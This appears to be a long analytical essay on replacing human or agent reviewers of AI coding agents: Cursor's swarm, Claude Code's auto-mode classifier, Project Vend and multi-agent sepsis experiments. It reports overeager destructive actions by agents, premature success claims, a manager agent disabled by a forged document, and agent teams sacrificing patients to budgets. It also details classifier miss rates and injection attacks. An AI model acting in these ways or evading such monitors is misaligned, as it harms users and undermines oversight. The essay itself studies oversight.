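### When a fixed test does better than another opinion

A fixed rule works best for faults a program can recognise, such as a missing file or a citation to a superseded report. The radiology rules could check that a transfer letter existed and belonged to the right patient, but they couldn't detect that it named the wrong side. Catching that error requires comparing the letter with the department's own report and deciding which to believe.

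Outside evidence helps when reading alone can't settle a question. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks the claims in research papers against other publications and, where possible, runs the papers' code. One paper claimed that its software generates city scenes from written instructions. The system ran the software with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district" and found that both runs passed identical descriptions to the part that draws the scene. A reviewer with only the paper would have had little reason to doubt the claim.

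When the system could not search for related publications, the share of known problems it found fell by 14.6 percentage points. When it could not run code, the share of doubtful or false claims that it marked as supported rose from 6.5% to 8.0% on the 28 papers that had code. This effect was probably small because running the code produced usable evidence for only 8 of those papers.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether a program or a language model should give the final verdict. Normally, a language model judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient and whether it supports or contradicts the claim, and a program combines those judgements by fixed rules. When a language model combined them instead, using the same evidence and written rules, the share of doubtful or false claims marked as supported rose from 6.8% to 12.4%.

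The language model also approved more of the sound claims, 80.9% compared with the program's 77.6%, but leniency alone doesn't explain the difference between them. In a lenient setting, the program approved 84.7% of the sound claims and only 10.4% of the doubtful or false ones, better than the language model on both measures. For this step, replacing an AI's opinion with a program reduced errors without holding up more sound work. Like the date and unit checks for financial agents, though, the program still depended on a language model to read the evidence correctly.

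## Cursor's coding agents after the integrator was removed

The reviewers in those experiments each dealt with one task at a time, so they delayed little work. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, had hundreds of worker agents changing the same program at once, and in an early version every change had to go through a single agent called the integrator. Cursor removed the integrator and counted this among its improvements. Its engineers have published many figures on the resulting system's speed, but none on the errors the integrator used to catch.

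### From equal agents to planners and workers

The test project was FastRender, a web browser that agents wrote from scratch. Cursor engineer Wilson Lin began with a single agent, which lost track of its work and kept announcing success too early. Lin then tried several agents with equal roles. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock let only one agent change the file at a time, but agents held it too long or forgot to release it. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) that twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. Replacing the lock with a looser system helped, but the agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes.

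*Towards self-driving codebases*, a follow-up published a month later, describes how Lin next gave the agents separate roles. A planner laid out the work, and an executor (usually called an orchestrator) handed tasks to workers. After each round, a judge decided whether the agents had met the goal or needed another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but every round took as long as its slowest worker.

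Lin merged the planner into the executor to speed things up, and dropped the judge because agents were reasonably good at following instructions to the end. The executor then began to pause at random, do the workers' tasks itself, merge their changes badly and declare the project finished too soon. It was now planning, assigning tasks, reviewing code, merging changes and deciding when to stop, and Lin concluded that it had too many jobs. This illustrates the risk of giving an orchestrator a reviewer's work, although the executor had also taken on planning, so the review duties may not have caused the overload.

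In the final design, a root planner splits the project into parts and can give a part to a subplanner, which can split it again. Each worker changes its own copy of the code and adds the result to the shared version without needing another agent's approval. It also sends the planner that requested the task a report with any concerns or departures from the plan.

### How one gate becomes a queue

The integrator checked quality with the whole program in view and combined the workers' changes, resolving any conflicts between them. Lin describes "hundreds of workers and one gate" but doesn't report how fast the integrator worked, so the following numbers are only illustrative.

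Suppose the integrator needs one minute per change, so it can handle 60 an hour. If each worker takes 20 minutes to produce a change, 20 workers would keep it fully occupied. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) summarises an interview in which Lin said that Cursor ran about 300 agents on each machine. If all 300 were workers, they would submit 900 changes an hour and the queue would grow by 840 an hour. After eight hours, 6,720 changes would be waiting, and a new one would wait almost five days.

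If workers have to wait for approval before starting another task, the queue stops growing, but about 280 of the 300 are waiting at any moment and the system produces no more than it would with 20 workers.

Long delays begin even before the integrator reaches its limit, because changes arrive in bursts and some take longer to review than others. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals and review times, the average time from submission to decision is

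1 ÷ (review rate − arrival rate)

With a review rate of 60 an hour, this gives two minutes when 30 changes arrive each hour, ten minutes when 54 arrive, and an hour when 59 arrive. Returned work also uses capacity. If the integrator returns one in five submissions and the workers resubmit them, each accepted change takes an average of 1.25 reviews, so 54 new changes an hour would require 67.5 reviews, more than the integrator can do.

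Waiting also makes each change harder to merge. A change that spends an hour in the queue has to fit a program that has changed up to 60 times in the meantime.

The browser system peaked at around 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour. At that rate, a single integrator would have had about 3.6 seconds to review each one. Several reviewers working in parallel could have read more, though someone would still have had to check that the changes worked together. Lin mentions trying different prompts before removing the integrator, but doesn't mention adding more integrators or sending them only the riskier changes.

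### What took over the integrator's work

Lin wrote in the January post that Cursor removed the integrator because it "created more bottlenecks than it solved" and workers "were already capable of handling conflicts themselves". The planners also tried to prevent conflicts by giving workers tasks that didn't overlap, and Lin told Willison that most commits had no conflicts.

Quality control moved mainly to automatic checks. The agents wrote in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many kinds of mistakes before the code can run. They also had the official specifications for web pages, and they compared screenshots of the browser's output with reference images. Other agents fixed the remaining errors when they came across them.

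The judge decided whether to run another round but did not approve individual changes, so it did not replace the integrator. It may not have been present for the main run. The January post describes a judge at the end of each cycle, but according to the follow-up, Lin removed it before the final design.

None of these replacements had the integrator's view of the whole program. A compiler, for example, can detect a missing function, but not that two groups of workers have built the same feature.

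### Leaving errors for later

At first, Lin required every commit to be completely correct. One typo could halt the whole system. Several workers would abandon their own tasks to fix it and get in each other's way. Lin then relaxed the rule and let small errors into the shared code, expecting another agent to fix them soon.

Lin reports that the error rate stayed "small and constant" but gives no figure. For software that people will use, Lin recommends a separate "green" branch, a copy of the code that an agent regularly updates and repairs before release. This moves a check to the end of the process, so it no longer delays every worker.

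A program can almost never work even if the error rate stays constant. The average number of unrepaired errors is the rate at which errors arrive multiplied by the time each one lasts. Suppose agents make 1,000 commits an hour, 2% of them stop the program from compiling, and each error lasts 15 minutes. Then 20 errors arrive an hour, and five are present on average. If they arrive independently, the chance that none is present at a given moment is e⁻⁵, so the program compiles about 0.7% of the time.

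Fixing an error later also depends on someone noticing it. An agent will run into another agent's typo when it tries to compile the program, but compiling won't reveal code that gives a wrong answer. Such errors could accumulate while the number of visible errors stays level.

### Did the browser work?

Two days after Cursor announced the browser, a developer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to compile it and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that none of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly and that Cursor had merged changes despite failing automated checks. One would expect this from a system that always has a few errors awaiting repair, but it also suggests that nobody had prepared a clean version before the announcement.

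The developer suspected that the agents had never tried to compile the code. That seems unlikely to be true of the system in general, since the activity log in Lin's later demonstration for Willison showed agents running the compiler's checks.

Cursor soon fixed the build and added instructions. In his post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison reports that he followed them and got a working browser. Google's home page and his blog were readable, with some obvious display faults, such as a huge plus sign near a search button.

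Lin responded to the criticism by saying that Cursor never meant the browser for outside use and had expected imperfections. Jonas Nelle, another Cursor engineer, "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today", as Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*. Oliver Medhurst, a software engineer formerly at Mozilla, found it impressive that the browser worked at all, but called it "definitely not a good browser engine" and "incredibly bloated", according to Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, which excerpts a report by The Register. Cursor's chief executive had put the code at three million lines. Medhurst pointed out that two other browser projects, Ladybird and Servo, do much more with about one million lines each.

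The developer behind the original complaint then built a simpler browser with one agent. It took three days and 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million lines for FastRender by the count in Willison's *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026). The two browsers differ in scope, and a person guided the single agent throughout, so the comparison can't show what effect removing the integrator had, but it does show that a large amount of code is poor evidence of progress.

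### The July swarm and its new reviewers

By July 2026, Cursor had a new system that peaked at about 1,000 commits per second, 3,600 times the browser system's peak. At that rate, a single gate would have had about a thousandth of a second for each commit. Cursor wrote its own version control software, which stores and combines changes, to handle the volume.

In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin now calls workers bad at resolving conflicts, because they tend to overwrite the other agent's change or give up their own. This contradicts one of the two reasons for removing the integrator. The new system divides much of the integrator's work among specialists:

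- A neutral agent resolves conflicts between changes.
- A reconciler merges design documents when planners have made contradictory decisions.
- An outside agent breaks up files that have grown too large, while the system blocks new commits to them.
- Review agents look for mistakes in the workers' output.

The first three act only when a particular problem arises, so a change that causes no conflicts doesn't wait for them. Lin doesn't say whether the review agents can block a commit or how much of the work they read.

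Cursor tried giving some review agents everything the worker had written while doing the task, some only its output, and some only the codebase. Others ran on different models. Lin argues that reviewers that miss different errors catch more between them. This fits the earlier calculations, but Lin gives no miss rates or correlations. Varying the material may matter more than varying the model, since a reviewer that never reads the worker's reasoning can't be primed by it as the Sydney nurses were.

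Lin tested the old and new systems by having them build a version of the SQLite database from its 835-page manual. Both used the same models and had the same amount of time. The agents never saw the test, a set of millions of database queries with known answers. Lin tried four combinations of models, and the most detailed comparison used Grok 4.5.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered correctly by the four-hour limit, all model combinations | 11–77% | 73–85% |
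| Commits in the first two hours, Grok 4.5 | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts, Grok 4.5 | over 70,000 in about two hours | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file, Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages, Grok 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of engine code, Fable 5 planner with Composer 2.5 workers | 64,305 | 9,908 |

(Cursor stopped the old Grok 4.5 run early because it was getting out of control.)

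The share of wrong answers is the closest thing to a defect rate in Lin's three posts. At four hours it was 15–27% for the new system, and every version of that system later answered all the queries correctly. This is good evidence that the new system is better at building a database. But the test covers query results, and Cursor had taken only a first look at the quality of the code it published.

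The review agents were only one of several changes that could explain the improvement. The new system also had different version control, different instructions for planners, shared design documents and a guide that agents wrote for one another. Lin suspects that review was a major contributor, but no run tested the new system without it. No run included the original integrator either, so the experiment can't show what was lost by removing it.

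The results weaken the case for judging the integrator's removal by throughput. With Grok 4.5, the old system made about 70 times as many commits as the new one and did worse, and Lin suspects that most of those commits were wasted effort. Much of the fall in conflicts may also have come from making fewer changes. The old run had about one conflict per commit. If the new run kept up its early pace for four hours, it made about 2,000 commits, so its rate could have been nearly one conflict for every two commits.

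The old run's 54 packages included three separate ones for SQL, the database's query language. A compiler would accept this duplication, but an integrator that could see the whole program might have caught it. Cursor dealt with it earlier in the process by telling planners never to let the same question be decided in two parts of the project.

A person still checks the result in the product Cursor sells. According to Cursor, the coordinator in its Projects feature writes no code and brings finished work back to the user. For large migrations, the company describes users checking each change closely at first, then less often as the fixes prove reliable. In September 2026 it also released two bots, which Lalkaka introduces in *Bots for the last mile*. One looks for security faults, and the other monitors a change after it goes live and acts if something breaks.

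### Amazon and the disputed sign-off rule

Amazon, by contrast, reportedly added review after its shopping site failed several times in early 2026. One outage lasted nearly six hours and stopped customers from completing purchases. The Financial Times, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, quoted a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, and reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

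Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false. Fortune (2026) also reported that the company denied that junior and mid-level engineers need such approval. Without the full note or an account from engineers who had to follow the rule, it is unclear whether the rule ever took effect.

The evidence for a broader tightening of checks is better. Treadwell wrote of adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop, according to internal documents obtained by CNBC and described in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that these practices were temporary and covered roughly 335 systems that can directly affect customers. Amazon had cut about 14,000 corporate jobs the previous October, mostly middle managers, but none of these reports offers evidence that the cuts caused the outages.

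Amazon also disputes that AI-written code was to blame. It says only one incident involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki. A senior engineer might have noticed that the advice was out of date, or might have relied on the same wiki. Amazon blames the damage on systems that let one person's mistake spread too far. Limiting how far a single change can reach would address that without adding another reviewer.

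Cursor could leave its browser broken for a while because nobody depended on it, but Amazon's customers could not check out until someone fixed the online shop. If the reports are right that the extra checks apply only to 335 critical systems, most changes would stay out of the queue.

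## Claude Code's approval prompts replaced by a classifier

Cursor removed an agent that reviewed changes, whereas Anthropic kept the review layer in its coding agent, Claude Code, and replaced the human reviewer with a language model. Claude Code used to ask its user before almost any step that could do damage. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a second model called the classifier decides whether to allow such a step. Auto mode became the default for most subscribers in August, and Anthropic's current documentation lists it as the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

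### What users approved

Under the old default, Claude Code asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer, such as one that deletes a folder), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users approved 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March, and 97% according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

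Careful users could also have produced these approval rates, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users' settings are better evidence of how closely they supervised Claude Code. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. For many users, auto mode therefore added a reviewer where there had been none.

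### What the classifier reads

Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow or forbid particular commands. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, with a few exceptions. The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and the launch of other agents.

Anthropic therefore removed the review layer for most edits and automated it for commands. A person used to see each edit before it happened, but most edits now happen without that review, although the user can inspect and undo them later.

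The classifier has to judge whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a program's code. The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager because the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve.

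The classifier gets the user's messages, the agent's actions (apart from simple lookups) and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, since a persuasive one could lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also withholds the files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. A separate program scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

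This is much like keeping one nurse's conclusion from the other, and it seems to work. In Anthropic's tests, a classifier that also read the agent's explanations and the results of its actions did worse at catching overeager behaviour. A classifier that read only the actions missed the least, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier also loses some useful information. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Anthropic now gives the classifier a few more facts, such as whether a project contains uncommitted work when the agent is about to run a command that would discard it.

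### Subagents and the return to a person

An agent in Claude Code can act as an orchestrator that gives tasks to subagents. Inside a subagent, the orchestrator's instruction replaces the user's message, so whatever the orchestrator requested looks authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with what the user asked for. It then applies the same rules to the subagent's actions as to the orchestrator's.

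The classifier can block a subagent before it starts. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and final report, but can only attach a warning. The orchestrator receives the report either way, so the warning has an effect only if the orchestrator acts on it.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user for approval. In March, if a run had no user to ask, Claude Code ended it at either limit. According to the current documentation, the agent now keeps working in such runs, but the blocked action still doesn't happen.

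### Fewer false alarms and more misses

The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter, instructed to block an action when in doubt, gives a one-word verdict. If it flags the action, a slower check reads the same material and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic tested the filter alone and then both stages together.

| Test set | Measure | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
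| 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check is a confirming layer, so it removes false alarms but adds misses. Of 10,000 sound actions, the filter would stop 850 and the slower check would release 810 of those.

If one action in a thousand were dangerous (a rate picked for illustration), the slower check would prevent about 809 false alarms among 10,000 actions but let through one more of the ten dangerous actions. A false alarm usually just makes the agent try again, while a deleted production database could easily do more harm than 800 extra attempts. By this count, the slower check seems a poor choice for high-stakes work.

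But false alarms also bring the prompts back. With the filter alone, a session would reach 20 blocks after about 235 sound actions, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. Users would soon be clicking through prompts again. By preventing this, the slower check may avoid more harm than it causes by letting some bad actions through.

The 17% miss rate is very uncertain because it corresponds to only 9 of the 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% would be about three and a half actions, so it is presumably an average over repeated runs. The rise in misses therefore amounts to five or six actions. Its size is uncertain, but its direction is clear because a confirming layer can only add misses.

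The 52 actions were also ones that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. The test therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier's miss rate on those could be quite different.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed change is not permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement on having no prompts, but "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

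### One dangerous command in each session

In August, Anthropic published a direct comparison between people and the classifier. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. They worked in a test environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

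Of the 1,053 commands, the testers refused 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them stopped, and the rest of this table is calculated from these figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Keeping the testers as a second layer behind the classifier would have lowered the escape rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%, because they caught 6 of the 116 commands it missed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

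Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt's timing was random, so the testers who saw it late may have differed from the others. Tiredness can't explain most of the testers' misses, since they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

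The testers are an imperfect stand-in for working developers. They had no project of their own to lose and may not have known which files mattered. A developer has much more reason to stop a command that would delete a month of their own work. But the testers may have been more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them, and many developers supervise several sessions at once. Developers' true rate could be higher or lower than 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher to match the classifier's.

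The commands also gave an advantage to a reviewer that judges text, because Anthropic describes them as clearly dangerous, while a real overeager action often looks like sensible problem-solving. The study measured only misses, so it can't show how many acceptable commands either reviewer would have stopped. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it announced the results along with its decision to make that product the default. A gap of 75 percentage points is too large to dismiss for that reason, but an independent replication with developers working on their own projects would be far more convincing.

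### Evidence from real sessions and outside tests

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. It detected such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If auto mode sessions were more likely to be flagged for harmless reasons, auto mode's percentage would be lower without any gain in safety.

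Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended beyond the examples Apollo had shared. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed.

Trajectory Labs tested planted instructions meant to turn the agent against its user, and none of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. This is only weak evidence that the classifier works, because just 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same generation of models with the approval checks switched off.

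In *Shall We Approve?*, a study from outside Anthropic, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that harm occurred in 14.8% of 682 coding tasks with auto mode, and in 19.7% when an agent ran without any approval. They used an OpenAI model as the classifier, and the agent without approval ran in different software, so neither figure measures the product as Anthropic sells it.

Wu and colleagues' more useful comparison changed what the reviewer could see. A command's text doesn't always show what it will do in a particular project, so they first ran each command in an isolated copy and gave the reviewer a short report of the effects. Within Claude Code, with the same models, this lowered harm from 14.8% to 10.0%.

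In another set of tasks, a reviewer that read the full conversation but did not see the commands' effects blocked 62% of harmless commands. With the report, it blocked 1%, and harm fell from 17.6% to 7.8%. The report lowered both error rates, whereas the slower check in auto mode lowered one but raised the other. The method is limited because nobody can undo a message or payment that has already left the isolated copy.

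### Approval fatigue and the overseer's skills

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying close attention to prompts after approving many of them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) blame the design of agent systems more than the people who use them. Users have to judge the safety of each step while doing their own work, and the agent produces plans and commands faster than they can read. People also tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, especially if they see it before forming their own view.

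Over the longer term, overseers may lose the skills they need. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a system does more of the work, so they are least prepared when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Someone who learns a new kind of work with an agent may never learn enough to check it.

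Mitchell and colleagues warn that poor oversight could also make later agents harder to oversee, though they have not shown this happening. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim.

They propose changes to both the software and the job:

- Users record their own view before they see the agent's.
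- The agent completes a unit of work and presents it as one batch, so that the user can judge related actions together.
- Employers plant known errors to find out whether reviewers still notice them, and respond to misses with a break or retraining.
- Reviewers rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- The person who approves the output is not someone who benefits from its approval.

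One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Others expect better explanations to solve the problem, but reading an explanation takes attention that is already scarce, and the explanation may be wrong. Still others think well-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such agents and that current rules still require human oversight.

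Their case against the old prompts is strong, but their remedies are mostly untested on coding agents. Anthropic's study compared the classifier with people answering a long series of small prompts, not with people who reviewed batches or took breaks. That job was badly designed, and the study leaves open how well people could do a better-designed one. Breaks alone would probably not be enough, since the catch rate was 17% early in a session. Asking people to make larger decisions might help more. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions, although many of those rejections presumably reflect taste rather than danger.

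Auto mode fits part of this advice because it saves people's attention for fewer decisions, but it also gives them less practice. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. A user who gets control back after three blocks may not have followed the session for hours.

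The blocked actions are at least worth that user's attention. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, the March error rates imply that about one in six blocked actions is dangerous. As in the mammography trial, people would review the cases where faults are concentrated, but they would never see the dangerous actions that the classifier allowed.

A prototype at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, put people in a similar position before auto mode existed. Vorwerck says an engineer there had a small model approve routine actions, about 90% of the total, and send sensitive ones to a person. That person kept the final decision without having to read everything.

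### What a person could still catch

The classifier compares actions with what the user asked for, so it can't tell when the user asked for the wrong thing. It also doesn't judge the quality of the work. If an agent put the retailer's 2025 figure beside a competitor's 2024 figure, the edit would go ahead without review because it would be an ordinary change to a project file. The old prompt would have given a person a chance, however small, to notice the mistake.

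Users also know things that never appear in the session, such as that a colleague is relying on a test database this week, and they know what they meant. Most of the classifier's examined misses came from misreading what the user had permitted, which the user could have clarified immediately. The six commands that only the testers caught are a poor measure of this advantage, because the testers were not pursuing goals of their own.

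Knowing the subject seems to matter more here than programming skill. Anthropic's research on Claude Code users found that people mostly decide what to build while the agent decides how, and that experts in the subject recover more easily from errors and misunderstandings.

But even experts may go along with an agent's view of what to do. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts study data with a coding agent and recommend a policy. The work included several choices between two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each. The analysts followed the agent on 86% of these choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

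Both options were reasonable, so analysts who followed the agent made no error, and the trial doesn't show that analysts would accept a plainly wrong goal. But the agent's preference also made analysts 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken, so recording one's own view first, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, may give only partial protection.

Some developers now decide whether to review an agent's actions themselves based on how much damage a mistake could do. One engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that he uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each action himself when the agent can change live systems. Anthropic also recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to such systems.

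Auto mode also leaves a later human check, because by default the classifier stops an agent from merging a proposed code change that no person has approved. The person then reviews finished work instead of single commands. A wrong goal is easier to see in finished work, but there may be too much of it to read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even the company's non-technical staff would need half of their working week to read everything their agents produce.

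## Manager agents and safety leads in teams of agents

Anthropic replaced a human reviewer with an AI one. Two other projects added an AI supervisor where there had been none, which is another way to test what difference a supervisor makes. In an office shop, an AI manager was supposed to limit generosity to customers but approved most of it. In software teams, making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole product often helped, but extra review by the team's manager did not.

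### A chief executive for an AI shopkeeper

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. At first Claudius worked alone, handed out discounts freely and lost money. For the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the companies added another agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's chief executive. Cash set sales targets, discussed strategy with Claudius over Slack and announced that it had to approve every financial decision.

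Discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently and approved about eight times as many.

A discount costs the shop part of the price, while a refund costs all of it, so giving fewer discounts but more refunds could have lost money. Anthropic doesn't give the real amounts, but suppose the shop had been giving 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10, at a cost of $300. With 80% fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, the cost would be $340. Judging Cash by the number of discounts would miss such a loss.

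The shop did start to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of Cash. Claudius had also moved to newer models, could now see what it had paid for each item, and could collect payment before placing an order. Staff had grown tired of haggling with it. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them, which added a check to its own work without adding a reviewer.

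Anthropic says Cash did poorly because it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. When an employee proposed fixing a price in advance for onions to be bought in January, Cash called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds. Neither agent saw a problem until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Anthropic also suspects that training models to be helpful made the agents behave like friends of the customer, and Cash had the same training.

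Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that two operations agents never tried to overrule or sidestep their CEO agent in months of work, but that the agents fed each other's excitement. When one proposed selling gym passes, the CEO replied that this would transform the "empire". The CEO and an operations agent sometimes chatted through the night about "eternal transcendence". A manager that reviews plans in this kind of conversation is unlikely to judge them independently.

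Cash's authority was also easy to take away. When Wall Street Journal reporters tested the shop in their newsroom, Claudius passed on a forged document saying the board had suspended Cash's power to approve spending. Cash accepted it, and everything in the shop became free. By contrast, when customers posing as an Andon Labs employee persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each, no order went out, because a person still had to make the final purchase and customers could not remove that check by talking to the agent.

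Andon Labs kept the manager role in its later businesses. Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026) describes a lead agent that acts as a "mechanical CEO" over agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. In August 2026 Luna, the agent managing a San Francisco store, recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote. People reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to Pandey's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (2026).

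The store was losing money in September, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Without a similar store that has no lead agent for comparison, it's impossible to say whether the lead agent increased or reduced the losses.

### Teams that sacrificed patients to the budget

Unlike the shop, the software experiments in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine on the same job, usually running each arrangement about 30 times per model. In the team, a project manager split the program into eight parts and assigned each to a coder. The coders shared a workspace but could not message one another. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, and the researchers tried five models, all from Anthropic.

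One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

No program could both catch 27 of the 28 sepsis cases in the 100-patient test set and stay within the budget of $1,000 per patient. That budget pays for treating 14 patients, so it covers at most half the cases. Catching 27 costs at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

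Single agents generally protected the patients better than teams did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

The other job was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A builder therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how capable its model is, or from how the same team did on another task.

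These gaps measure how the agents chose between two goals they had been given, so they aren't quite miss rates. A program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score, at a cost of $4,000 per patient. The gaps may also be partly specific to Anthropic's models. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models.

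### How nobody came to check the whole program

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to act less because others could act instead. The idea comes from experiments on bystanders by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané. In one, participants heard what sounded like another person having a seizure. 85% helped when they thought only they could hear it, compared with 31% when they thought four others could too (Pan, 2026).

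An agent is assigned a task and trained to follow instructions closely, so it may stay within that task even though it has no fear of looking foolish. Developers often want this, since an agent that rewrites other agents' code uninvited could do a lot of damage. But if all eight coders stay within their own parts, none of them is responsible for the program as a whole.

To look for this, the researchers had a language model read every agent's transcript. It recorded whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, seen it fail patients, and tried to fix it. It also recorded whether agents who saw a failure said someone else should deal with it or argued that it didn't need fixing. With Mythos Preview, teams tested the program, discovered failures and tried to fix them less often than single agents did, even though one agent out of nine was enough for a team to count.

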